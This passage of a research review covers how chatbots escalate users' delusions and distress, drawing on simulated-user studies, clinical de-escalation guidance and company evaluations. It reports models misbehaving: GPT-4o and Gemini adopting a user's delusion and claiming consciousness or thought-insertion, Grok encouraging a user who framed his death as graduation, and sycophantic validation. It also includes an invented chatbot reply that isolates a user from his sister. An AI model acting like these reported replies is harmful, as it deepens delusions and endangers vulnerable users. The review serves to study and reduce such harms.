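As a check, the researchers continued 766 of the conversations that had stopped early to the full 10 turns. The average conversation score went up by only 0.23 points, and 83.5 per cent of conversations stayed in the same group. If most bad replies had been isolated accidents, many of these conversations would have moved to the recovery group. So the rise is probably real, though its steepness is uncertain and it occurred under deliberate pressure.

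Some conversations must also have stopped for reasons other than failure. If 766 conversations stopped early, at most 44 ran to the end, so at least 46 of the 90 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped early, even though that model almost never failed. The simulated user must sometimes have given up or decided that the conversation was complete.

### Changing one message

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether a single message could change the course of a conversation. In about 500 conversations, they found the first reply that scored 7 or more and tried two changes.

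They first rewrote the user's message just before that reply to be calmer but still in character, then had the chatbot answer again. The new answers were much less concerning than answers to the original message. This supports the suspicion that users' increasing pressure caused some of the rise over turns.

They then replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a calmer one and left the user's message unchanged. After the simulated user responded, the chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in a matched conversation that kept the bad reply. Over five further turns, scores stayed about 0.41 points lower, with no significant sign that the benefit was fading.

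This is evidence of cause and effect, because the two versions were identical up to the changed message. But 0.41 points is a modest gain on a 10-point scale after a reply that scored at least 7. Rewriting the user's message had an effect about four times as large, relative to how much each effect varied between conversations. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the calmer user message came immediately before the scored reply, while the calmer chatbot reply gave an adversarial user another chance to push. A real person who felt calmer might have pushed less, which would have made the benefit larger.

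### The same message after 0, 50 and 116 turns

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, controlled for changes in the user by sending models the same message after different amounts of conversation history. First, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website. Lee became convinced that reality is a computer simulation. ChatGPT took the name Anima, claimed to be developing consciousness, and helped him keep a log of the evidence.

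The researchers then gave five other models this history as if it were their own. They tested each model with the full history, the first 50 turns or no history, followed by one of 12 test messages in which Lee said, for example, that thoughts were being put into his head or that he planned to stop his medication. Four more messages made sense only after the full history. Human coders scored the replies from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting a delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as questioning it or lowering the emotional intensity.

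| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of more delusional history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risk was already 1.65 with no history and didn't rise significantly |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12, and safety fell from 0.71 to 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then slipped to 2.47 |
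| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, and risk fell from 0.33 to 0.04 |

When asked whether it was conscious with no conversation history, GPT-4o denied having emotions or consciousness. After 116 turns, it answered, "I am an emergent mind". Gemini at first denied sending thoughts into Lee's head, but with the full history it said it was.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, became more cautious as the conversation grew longer. With no conversation history, it rejected the idea when Lee asked for experiments to test the simulation, but still offered some perceptual tests. After 50 turns, it refused to help and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed in a way that could put him at risk. Claude often stopped the conversation with a phrase such as "I need to pause here", admitted that it had helped build the delusion, and urged Lee to contact other people.

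Gemini sometimes tried to protect Lee without questioning his delusion. For example, it urged him to stay on his mood stabilisers, saying they would help him keep cataloguing glitches in the simulation. This advice works only while the user accepts the chatbot's reading of the delusion. The most serious test was a message in which Lee described his own death as a kind of graduation. Grok encouraged him and did so again in four of five repeat runs.

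The coders also scored flattery separately from validation of a belief. GPT-4o praised Lee only mildly, at 1.00 out of 3, but scored 2.13 for accepting his delusions. Across the models, praise didn't reliably accompany the risky behaviours. The coders also scored whether a model added new delusional material, a closer measure of amplification. GPT-4o averaged 1.44 and Grok 2.08, while Gemini reached 2.67 after the full history. Warmth wasn't a reliable sign of danger either, since Claude's replies after the full history were the warmest in the study. Nobody knows whether that warmth would make Lee more willing to accept a challenge or more attached to the chatbot.

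### Does length always erode safeguards?

In these results, safeguards did not always weaken as a conversation got longer. Claude and GPT-5.2 seem to have used the history as evidence that Lee was unwell, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini adopted the view of the world it contained. Testing only first messages would have made GPT-4o look much safer than it was after a long conversation, and GPT-5.2 somewhat less safe.

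But Nicholls and colleagues can't isolate the effect of length, because the content also changed as the conversation grew longer. By turn 116, Lee thought he was a system administrator who could edit reality, which should worry any competent reader more than an odd opening question from a stranger. A useful control would be 116 turns about recipes and spreadsheets, followed by the same test messages.

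The replies in the history also came from another model. Claude Opus 4.5 might never have called itself Anima, so the test shows how well it recovers from a bad conversation, not whether it would have helped produce a delusional spiral from the start. The situation is still realistic, because users sometimes continue old conversations after a company changes the model.

The sample is also small, with each model replying only once to each of 12 messages at each conversation length. The coders knew how much history came before each reply. Claude's safety score fell slightly between 50 and 116 turns, and in a few replies after the full history it accepted parts of the delusion. With so few replies, this could be chance or the start of the erosion seen in the other models. Real spirals can also last far longer than Lee's 116 turns. The longest conversation in the logs that Moore and colleagues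 studied had 5,067 messages.

### ChatGPT's website and its API

Researchers usually test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use them. The public mostly uses a website or an app, where the company may add its own instructions, filters and memory. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of access in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*.

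They adapted Spiral-Bench, a test built by Sam Paech, who also worked on their study. In Spiral-Bench, a simulated user talks to a chatbot for 20 turns, starting with one of 30 prompts about subjects such as conspiracies, AI consciousness or a grand new theory. GPT-5 then scores every reply for behaviours such as pushback, sycophancy and escalation. In the first results, from summer 2025, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic and less inclined to escalate than GPT-4o. Yeung and colleagues also found substantial differences between models using Psychosis-bench, another 2025 test of how models handle delusions over several turns.

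Kirgis and colleagues used 14 opening prompts and had Kimi K2, an open model, play the user. Research assistants pasted Kimi K2's messages into the ChatGPT website for some conversations, while others went through the API. Two of the assistants graded every reply in the resulting 56 conversations.

GPT-4o's harmful behaviours were nearly twice as frequent and strong through the API as on the website, where it also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two and behaved slightly worse on the website. GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour on the website, so the gap through the API must have been roughly sixfold or more. API tests can therefore rank two models correctly but exaggerate the difference between them.

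GPT-5 did better on the website, but it was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. An early GPT-5 on the same website also helped to build Lee's simulation over 116 turns. When the team retested the same API endpoint two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. OpenAI can change a model without changing its name, so any score can quickly go out of date.

The ratios are rough because each condition had only 14 conversations. The two assistants agreed only moderately about single behaviours, with a correlation of 0.41, but the main results held whichever grader the team used. The team ran the conversations in ChatGPT's temporary chats, which keep earlier conversations from influencing later ones. This makes the experiment cleaner but leaves out stored memory, which may have made John Jacquez's psychosis worse. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*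 (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues, who found that personalisation can give real users different answers than the bare model gives to the same prompts.

SIM-VAIL and Lee's study both tested models through an API, so their scores don't measure what ChatGPT users received. Their rankings do broadly agree with the website results.

### Co-rumination with simulated patients

In the studies described so far, the judges scored only the chatbot. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) also tried to track the user's state. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro play 15 patients with alcohol problems in 369 therapy sessions with AI "therapists", including ChatGPT and a popular psychologist character on Character.AI.

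Before answering, each simulated patient works through five steps:

1. It interprets the therapist's message in light of its own beliefs and goals.
2. It updates ten ratings from 1 to 5, such as hopelessness and tolerance of distress.
3. It writes down why they changed.
4. It picks a way of handling the emotion, such as changing the subject or venting.
5. It writes its reply.

For example, if the therapist suggests giving up alcohol completely, a simulated patient who feels beyond help may take this as an impossible demand, and its hopelessness score may rise from 4 to 5.

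Six professionals and three students with knowledge of addiction treatment reviewed a sample of 30 sessions. Some of them spotted co-rumination, in which therapist and patient got "stuck in a loop" of hopeless talk and the therapist kept reflecting the patient's feelings back when it should have redirected the conversation. One patient's recorded reasoning included the line "This feels validating, but confirms my hopelessness". Here the therapist seems to have validated both the patient's feeling and the belief that things were terrible.

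This is one of the few tests for a shared negative mood and not just a shared delusion, but the reviewers' comments don't show how common such loops were. The method may also have partly caused the loops. One reviewer described two AIs having a "metaphor argument" that neither could leave, whereas a person might have got bored and stopped. The patient's hopelessness is also only a number that Gemini chose because it seemed to fit the character. The reviewers rated the patients' realism at a respectable 3.77 out of 5, but a believable simulated patient can still react differently from a real one.

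### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI also test their own models. Nicholls and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card (a technical report) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a measure of how much the model encourages delusions and reports a marked improvement on the previous generation. OpenAI reports that its updates after GPT-5 better handle mental health and users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro focused on catastrophic risks rather than this kind of harm.

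The claims by Anthropic and OpenAI are self-reported, and each company chose what to measure. They are more credible than most self-reported claims because human coders in outside tests found Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant much safer with Lee than the other three models. Later models may not be as safe. The newest model in the outside tests, GPT-5.2 Instant, came out in December 2025. SIM-VAIL found that newer models weren't always better, and OpenAI has sometimes made its models warmer again after users complained that they had become cold.

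### What simulated users can't show

Tests with simulated users can't measure how often harm happens in real conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor", meaning a minimum level of risk in conversations about mental health. That seems wrong, because their simulated user tries to make the chatbot fail and most people don't, so the test could overstate the risk. It could also understate the risk, because ten turns may miss problems that appear only after a thousand. The scores are good for comparing chatbots under the same pressure, but they don't set a minimum or maximum for the risk in ordinary use.

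The realism checks are also limited. Doctors in the SIM-VAIL study found 80 per cent of the simulated users' messages plausible or genuine, but they saw each message with only the reply to it. A conversation made up of plausible messages may still be unrealistic, because real people change the subject, go to bed and come back in a different mood.

The most important limitation of simulated conversations is that they don't show how a real user would respond to a better reply. A simulated user instructed to keep seeking validation will do so however kindly the chatbot disagrees. A real person might feel relieved, or might feel betrayed and switch to a chatbot that agrees. If Claude tells Lee to call a friend, we can't learn from a simulation whether he would call.

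Researchers could test how far to trust simulated users by comparing them with real ones. They could give a model the first half of a real conversation, with the person's permission, and have it write the user's next messages. If the simulated user became delusional faster than the person did, or held on to a belief that the person had begun to doubt, the simulations would be exaggerating the escalation. Researchers could start with the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, though people who have recovered from a delusion would need to be comfortable with a model continuing it in their voice.

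## What kind of reply calms without dismissing?

Clinicians recommend replies that take a feeling seriously, use a calmer tone than the user's, and leave open whether the belief behind the feeling is true. Trials of therapy for persecutory delusions support part of this approach. The rest is based mostly on the judgement of experienced staff, and almost none of the evidence comes from conversations with chatbots.

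### Should a reply match the feeling or the facts?

Suppose two people send a chatbot equally furious messages. One came home to find that burglars had taken her laptop and her late father's watch. The other has waited since morning for a colleague to answer an email and has decided she is snubbing him, but she is on a plane. If a reply should be as intense as the user's emotion, both users should get the same outrage, but if it should be only as intense as the facts warrant, only the burglary victim should get it.

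The second standard is better. The woman's anger fits the burglary, so matching it with "That's vile, and I'm so sorry about the watch" is about right, and a cool list of insurance steps would seem to belittle what happened to her. The same outrage on behalf of the man with the email might help him write something he will regret when the plane lands.

This standard also rules out replies that are too calm, such as one that treats the burglary as a small inconvenience. The man still deserves some sympathy, because waiting all day for an answer is frustrating.

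A chatbot usually gets only one side of a conflict. A man who misreads a colleague's delayed email may write that she is ignoring him on purpose again, and so might someone whose colleague really had been ignoring them for months. A chatbot can usually believe a user who reports a burglary, because people are rarely mistaken about one, but it should be more careful with claims about other people's motives, which users can only infer.

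When a chatbot can't tell whether someone hurt the user deliberately, it is better to make the strong words conditional, as in "If she's doing this on purpose, that's a rotten way to treat you", and then ask what happened. It can make its next response stronger or milder once it knows more. Aiming for the average of the possibilities doesn't work well. If anger of 8 out of 10 would fit a deliberate snub, 2 would fit a delayed reply, and the two are equally likely, a response at 5 suits neither case.

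Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *What Users Cannot See*. They accept that agreeing with a user's moral judgement can be right when someone has treated the user unfairly. They judge a reply by whether it treats an uncertain interpretation as settled, goes further than the user did, or leaves room for other views.

### What clinicians do

Staff in psychiatric emergency departments often have to calm people whose story they can't check. *Verbal De-escalation of the Agitated Patient*, by Richmond, Berlin and colleagues, offers them guidance on behalf of the American Association for Emergency Psychiatry. One aim is to help patients manage their distress and regain control of their behaviour, without coercion that would agitate them further. A handout, *Ten Domains of De-escalation*, lists the main headings. Some, such as staying two arm's lengths away, apply only in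 person, but others would work in a chat, including being concise, identifying what the person wants and feels, agreeing or agreeing to disagree, and offering choices.

Naming a feeling shows people that they have been understood, without taking a position on what caused it. Advice published by MDedge on interviewing people with psychosis recommends using the patient's own words and avoiding clinical ones such as "delusion". *Protocol for the management of psychiatric patients with psychomotor agitation* recommends simple language and a gentle, assured tone, which is the opposite of emotional mirroring.

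Clinicians also avoid flatly contradicting a delusion. Arnold and Vakhrusheva (2016), in *Resist the negation reflex*, argue that a therapist who hears a delusion may feel compelled to deny it to protect their own sense of a stable reality. The denial provokes reactance, the urge to resist pressure, and the patient holds the belief more firmly, which invites another denial. If they are right, a chatbot and a user can escalate each other through argument as well as through agreement.

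*Helping Patients With Persecutory Delusions Find Safety* (Freeman, 2026) describes an alternative for people who believe that others intend to harm them. The therapist doesn't dispute the fear and accepts that it may be partly or wholly correct. The therapist first explains why the fear makes sense, given what the person has felt or heard, and then how it harms them, such as through constant worry and lost activities. The therapist then makes a narrow suggestion about safety in the present: "It may be okay to visit the local café, for instance." Finally, the therapist points out what the person could do again if that were true.

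Later, the therapist introduces other explanations for what the person has taken as evidence. A racing heart on the bus may be a sign of anxiety rather than a warning about the passengers. The same approach works for ordinary anger. For example, someone could ask the man with the email whether his colleague might be travelling.

Bringing in other people also matters, because persecutory fears often drive friends and family away, and visiting relatives can be one of the first things a patient tries again. It matters even more for a chatbot, which can't check what is happening outside the person's window or notice that they haven't changed their clothes for a week.

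### How much evidence is there?

Freeman's approach has the best support. In a randomised trial, researchers compared one of his programmes, Feeling Safe, with befriending, which offers friendly company without the therapy. Freeman says this programme and a six-month online version both succeeded in evaluations with patients whose delusions had persisted despite medication. But the programmes also treat worry and poor sleep and have patients test their fears in real situations, so a trial of the whole package can't show how much the therapist's wording contributed.

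The advice against contradiction rests on weaker evidence. Freeman, Isham and Waite, in *A counterweight model for understanding and treating persecutory delusions*, say that direct challenge seldom changes such beliefs. Arnold and Vakhrusheva go further and say that challenge strengthens them, but their paper is conceptual, so it explains how this could happen without measuring how often it does.

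Seiyad, Nimako and colleagues (2026) found 36 studies for their review, *Verbal de-escalation techniques for the prevention and management of workplace violence*. Calm tone, empathetic listening, validation and joint problem-solving came up repeatedly. But the studies of training mostly reported that staff felt more knowledgeable and confident, which doesn't show that patients became calmer. The field also relies heavily on guidance by Richmond and colleagues, which draws on what experienced practitioners have found to work and received 12 of the 31 citations between the studies. Another review, *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation*, calls the evidence low-quality and notes that some guidelines rely more on expert opinion.

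*Trauma-informed Care Training in Trauma and Emergency Medicine* describes an emergency department where staff used restraints significantly less after four hours of training from the same project as the guidance. The department also changed its procedures and monitored staff, so the training may not account for the whole reduction.

### A fear of being watched

In this invented exchange, a man writes to a chatbot late one evening, "The guy in the flat opposite was at his window again when I got home. Third time this week. I think he's watching me."

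In the escalating version, the chatbot replies, "Three times in a week isn't a coincidence. Trust your instincts. Have you noticed anything else strange?" This reply treats his guess as settled and asks only for evidence that fits it. He remembers that his post came late on Tuesday and his phone has been running hot. The chatbot answers that a hot phone can mean spyware, and that someone who intercepts his post may be tracking his movements. He first suspected one neighbour, but the chatbot has now described an organised operation.

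He mentions his sister thinks he's just tired. "She means well, but she hasn't seen what you've seen," the chatbot replies. "Be careful who you tell." This discourages him from talking to the one person who has offered another view. In his fourth message he says he'll sit by the front door all night, and the chatbot tells him to keep the lights off and report everything he sees. Freeman calls such precautions defences. They help a delusion last, because someone who stays on guard never learns that nothing would have happened without the precautions. All four replies are fairly calm, so the chatbot has escalated his fear without mirroring it.

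In the calming version, the chatbot answers his first message with "That sounds unnerving, especially three times in one week. I can't tell from here why he was at the window. What was he doing when you saw him?" The chatbot acknowledges his fear, admits what it doesn't know, and asks a question whose answer could support or weaken his suspicion. It doesn't tell him that nobody is watching, because it has no evidence for that.

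The man says his neighbour was just standing there and then looked straight at him. "I can see why that gave you a jolt," the chatbot replies. "He might be keeping an eye on you. Or he might stand there most evenings and have looked up because your light came on. Which fits better with what you've seen?" Freeman similarly suggests to patients that nearly everyone looks up when somebody enters a room. The chatbot offers the innocent explanation alongside the feared one, so the man can consider it without first having to defend his own view.

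He takes offence anyway. "So you think I'm making it up. My sister says I'm just tired." The chatbot answers, "No, I believe you saw him. I just don't know what it means. It does sound as if this is wearing you out. How much are you sleeping? And could your sister come round tomorrow evening and take a look with you?" It agrees about what he saw without arguing over what it means. It asks about sleep because poor sleep helps sustain persecutory delusions, and he can do something about his sleep whatever the neighbour is doing. Inviting his sister gives her a way to help him other than disagreeing.

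He says he has been sleeping three hours a night and plans to sit by the door. "Three hours a night would put anyone on edge," the chatbot replies. "With the door locked, it may be safe enough to sleep tonight. You could ring your sister before bed, and your doctor in the morning about the sleep. If anyone threatens you or tries to get in, call the police." The chatbot makes only a narrow claim about safety, as Freeman does about the café. The advice about the police matters because he might be right about his neighbour. The reply also gives him a reason to stop chatting and go to bed.

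The man may reject all of this. Some patients explain away every quiet day as a trick to make them lower their guard, which Freeman calls a blocking belief. Freeman recommends discussing the advantages and disadvantages of acting on the belief. If the man were planning to confront his neighbour, he would need urgent help from other people, and better wording from a chatbot wouldn't be enough.

### When distress comes with a delusion

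*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can support a distressed user without endorsing a delusion. The researchers started with 40 cases reported in sources such as news stories and court documents, and had Claude Opus 4.6 recombine features of these cases into 30 fictional users. Each user depended emotionally on an AI, believed that an AI was sentient or godlike, or believed in a spiritual mission.

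These simulated users had 16-turn conversations with six models in two versions, one with the delusion and one with the distress alone. The conversations began casually and ended with four turns about self-harm, suicide or harming others. The judge model's safety scores agreed well with those of human annotators.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5 per cent of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 per cent, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61 per cent. All six stayed below 6 per cent when the user had no delusion, but this means little because there was almost nothing to endorse.

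Referrals to outside help are more informative, since a suicidal user needs them with or without a delusion. In the last four turns, the smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, suggested help in 37.2 per cent of replies to users with distress alone and 8.3 per cent of replies to users who also had a delusion. GPT-5.5, Claude and Llama-3.3-70B suggested help more often when there was a delusion. When the researchers asked the models to rate the user's distress, the models detected it nearly as often in both versions. The delusion seems to have changed how the weaker models responded to distress more than whether they could detect it.

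The effect of a delusion also depended on the level of distress. Across all the models, a delusion raised the odds of a referral by 62 per cent when distress was mild, but lowered them by about 37 per cent once users talked about harm. Whether users spent longer in mild or in moderate distress beforehand made no detectable difference. This was a limited test of changing distress, because every user got worse on a fixed schedule, whatever the reply.

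Empathy and safety conflicted in the open models. When these models validated the feelings of a user with a delusion, 73 to 81 per cent of those replies also endorsed the delusion or enabled harm. For users with distress alone, the figure was 28 to 38 per cent. Aquilina and colleagues attribute the failure to a build-up of accepted premises, which they call "narrative debt". The longer a model went along with a delusion, the less likely it was to suggest help (correlation −0.44).

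Their conclusion that validating feelings wasn't the cause is only partly convincing. Long runs of emotional validation also went with fewer referrals, to the same degree whether or not a delusion was present. A model that keeps sympathising may never suggest seeing a doctor.

But being safe and acknowledging users' feelings don't always conflict. GPT-5.5 was about as safe as Claude Haiku 4.5 and dismissed users' feelings less, scoring 0.38 for dismissiveness on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with Claude's 0.71. Human annotators often disagreed about what counts as dismissive, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

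The researchers then tried seven changes to how the four open models prepared their replies. Having a model assess the user's distress first made it less likely to enable harm, but only when there was no delusion. According to the abstract, this step "backfires" when there is a delusion. However, the reported odds of enabling harm in that case were 0.97 times the odds without the step, which suggests that the benefit disappeared but the step did not increase harm.

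The most successful change was to have the model check for delusional beliefs and then write itself advice on how to reply. The model then endorsed delusions less and suggested help more often, though still less often than with users who had no delusion. The check on its own had no clear effect on endorsement. It was also unreliable, since OLMo-3-7B missed 80 per cent of delusional messages and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62 per cent of ordinary ones. Having the model summarise the conversation first made it suggest help less often, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion.

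These results may not apply to the man at his window, because none of the simulated users had a persecutory delusion. The conversations also diverged after the first few turns, so the comparisons between methods are less exact than a test on identical histories would be.

### The case for warmth

Warmth has benefits, so earlier evidence that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate doesn't mean chatbots should be cold. Chi and colleagues cite a two-week randomised trial in which people who used Woebot, a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, reported fewer symptoms of depression. Aquilina and colleagues note similar short-term results for another chatbot, Tess, but add that reviews found little advantage over other active treatments. Both chatbots followed a structured programme, so the trials don't show how much their friendliness helped.

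People also want warmth, but they don't want a chatbot to mirror every emotion. In *Social and Emotional Etiquette of Chatbots*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2020) interviewed 18 people about how an emotionally aware chatbot should respond to them. Participants wanted it to share their happiness, but to answer sadness with compassion and interest, and frustration with nonjudgmental support. When they were angry, they expected it to disengage or calm them down, and one suggested it threaten to turn itself off.

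The interviews took place in 2019, and none of the 18 participants had used a chatbot built for open-ended conversation. Someone who is actually furious may want an ally more than they would have predicted. Still, the distinction makes sense, because sharing someone's joy about a new job usually does no harm, while sharing their despair can make it seem more justified.

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI companions, makes the same distinction. In the test, 28 models each talked to 500 simulated users for 20 turns, in Chinese and again in English, and other models scored them from 1 to 10 on ten capabilities. When a user shares good news, a model scores highest if it matches their excitement and asks about the details. Replying "Don't get too excited" earns about 3. For negative feelings, the test rewards specific validation but not matching the user's energy.

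Matching a user's excitement is a good rule when they have a new job, but a risky one when they show mania or grandiosity. On its own, the rule would penalise a chatbot for responding sceptically to Allan Brooks's claimed mathematical discovery. The test does reward "calibrated challenge", in which the model validates a feeling before gently questioning a distorted belief. But it does so only when users condemn themselves, as in "I'll always be alone", and not when they overrate their ideas.

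The most common failure was warmth without substance, such as empty encouragement or forced cheerfulness. Liu and colleagues give the example of a woman who is terrified of getting married. The warmest-sounding reply is to call her "sweetheart", tell her that her fear is normal and promise that the couple will be very happy. This dismisses her as much as a cold reply would, because it reassures her without asking what she fears, which is losing control over her life.

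GPT-4o, the model in most of the reported cases, ranked 27th of 28 in both languages. Three models built for role-play were also near the bottom. The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether a friend or counsellor would have scored better.

### Do people notice when a reply endorses too much?

Chi and colleagues tested whether people can tell replies that are only supportive from replies that also reinforce a doubtful interpretation. They gave GPT-5.6 nearly 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice, and had it answer each post with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two other models scored the replies for soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation), and endorsing the user's account of what caused the situation or who was to blame. The table shows how much the friend and therapist replies differed from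 those written with no special instructions, in standard deviations. The last column gives ratings by 94 people who read a sample of the replies.

| Role | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing | Helpfulness (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 | 2.87 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 | 2.78 |

The model endorsed more and reframed less in the "friend" role than in the other role, but readers found the two about equally helpful. When the researchers asked readers to look for endorsement, they identified, by majority vote, 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. Endorsement was hard to spot partly because it rarely came with heated language. The friend role did not make the model more likely to intensify the emotion. Venting posts also received more endorsement than requests for advice,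 so people who were already upset were more likely to be endorsed.

This is good evidence that approval ratings can miss a difference in what replies do. It is weaker evidence that people prefer worse support, because nobody measured how the users fared and some of the endorsement may have been deserved. The trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement. The readers were also judging replies to other people's problems. Cheng and colleagues' participants, who judged replies about themselves, did prefer approval.

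### Do calm replies silence justified anger?

Calming replies can be warm. In Chi and colleagues' study, replies in the therapist role soothed more and endorsed less than ordinary replies, and readers didn't rate them lower. Claude Opus 4.5's replies to Lee, the simulated user with the long delusional history, were also warm and safe. Some calming replies do feel cold, and an angry person who gets a flat reply may become angrier. A reply is more likely to feel cold when it corrects the person without first acknowledging how they feel.

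The objection about justified anger is more serious. Anger moves people to complain about unpaid wages or leave someone who mistreats them, and a chatbot that always tries to calm it would favour whoever had wronged them. A chatbot can partly avoid this by responding in proportion to the facts. If an employer has withheld two months' pay, it can take the user's side in a steady tone, saying plainly that this is wrong and helping to write a firm demand.

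Looking for innocent explanations can also do harm. A chatbot shouldn't encourage someone whose partner has threatened them for months to think that the partner is merely stressed. Freeman's method assumes that patients are about as safe as most people in everyday situations, though he recognises that some are more vulnerable and that people face hostility over their ethnicity or gender. A chatbot can't make that assumption about a stranger. Before it suggests another explanation for a frightening event, it should ask what the other person has actually said or done and whether the user is safe now.

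## Which training and product choices reduce escalation?

Further training can make a chatbot's replies calmer and less likely to endorse a delusion, at least in developers' own tests. Much less is known about product measures such as break reminders, because companies have published almost nothing about how users fared afterwards. In randomised trials lasting several weeks, people liked friendlier and more agreeable chatbots and felt more understood by them, but their mental health was no better as a result.

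### OpenAI's work with clinicians

In October 2025, OpenAI described an update to GPT-5 prepared with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. Some wrote ideal replies, and some rated the replies of old and new models. OpenAI wanted the model to support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that might be linked to distress, respond with empathy to signs of delusion or mania, and notice indirect hints of suicide risk. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, then used them to train and score the model.

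| Subject | Unwanted replies in real chats, compared with GPT-5 in August | Unwanted replies in hard cases judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable replies in automated tests, August and October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | −65% | −39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | −65% | −52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | −80% | −42% | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the most credible of these figures because people judged more than 1,800 replies. They also show the smallest gains, partly because they use a different model, GPT-4o, for comparison. In hard conversations about psychosis or mania, the new model still gave about six unwanted replies for every ten from GPT-4o.

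The automated tests probably make the update look better than it was. OpenAI built them around conversations that existing models handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), so the August version was likely to score poorly. A model with different weaknesses would have scored higher even if it was no safer overall. Language models also graded the replies.

The clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. If half the replies were bad, two people guessing at random would agree half the time, so the clinicians still disagreed a lot about what a good reply is. One of OpenAI's own examples shows why. A frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the new model acknowledges the fear but answers, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." Freeman's method for persecutory delusions avoids such flat denial.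 The reply is also several hundred words long, which is a lot for someone in a panic.

OpenAI reports that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, but the published chart covers conversations in which users ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm. Refusing such a request after many turns is easier than noticing that the whole conversation has helped build a delusion.

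Outsiders can't check the figures from real chats because the chats are private. The nearest independent evidence is that GPT-5.2 Instant, released two months later, did well with Lee, the simulated user with a long delusional history. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two newer OpenAI models, using 14 scripted conversations of ten turns each. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. The score for avoiding harmful or overreaching advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28, and in a conversation about panic attacks it fell by two points. Newer models may detect crises more often but also give more advice that is better left to a professional. The test is only a rough check on the October update, since GPT-5-mini isn't the model that OpenAI updated and the researchers' own software scored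 the replies.

### Later changes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) is about danger that builds up slowly. The company trained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of earlier warning signs in the same conversation. It also introduced safety summaries, which are short notes that a specialised model writes about earlier conversations in rare, high-risk cases. If someone describes a plan to hurt himself on Monday and asks a related question in a new conversation on Wednesday, ChatGPT can take the plan into account.

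In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe replies improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains for GPT-5.5 Instant were 39 and 52 per cent respectively. These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no starting rates. A 50 per cent improvement could be a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90 per cent. The tests used simulated high-risk conversations, and OpenAI reports no outcomes for users.

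This monitoring of whole conversations covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or mania on their own. It might have caught Alex Taylor's talk of revenge, but it would probably have missed Allan Brooks's conversation, which was about mathematics.

Anthropic has tested whether its models can recover when a conversation has already gone wrong. It gives a model an older conversation that a user shared through the feedback button, presents the earlier replies as the model's own, and has the model write the next one. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately or changed course.

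| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New conversations about suicide and self-harm | 56% | 78% | not given | 86% |
| Old conversations about suicide, self-harm or mental health struggles | 36% | 73% | not given | 91% |
| Old conversations that may contain sycophancy | not given | 16.5% | 37% | 10% |

Opus 4.5 recovered well when the user was in obvious trouble but seldom changed course after ordinary flattery. The last row makes the models look worse than they are, because Anthropic didn't select the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. Anthropic still sees a lot of room for improvement and thinks warmth is part of the reason. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which helped on this test but sometimes felt excessive to users. Aquilina and colleagues found Haiku 4.5 more dismissive of feelings than GPT-5.5.

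By spring 2026 Anthropic was using real conversations to study when Claude is sycophantic. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do. Another Claude model judged 9 per cent of them sycophantic, with higher rates for conversations about relationships (25 per cent) and spirituality (38 per cent). The rate was 18 per cent when the user pushed back and 9 per cent otherwise. The spirituality figure is worrying because several of the reported delusions were religious.

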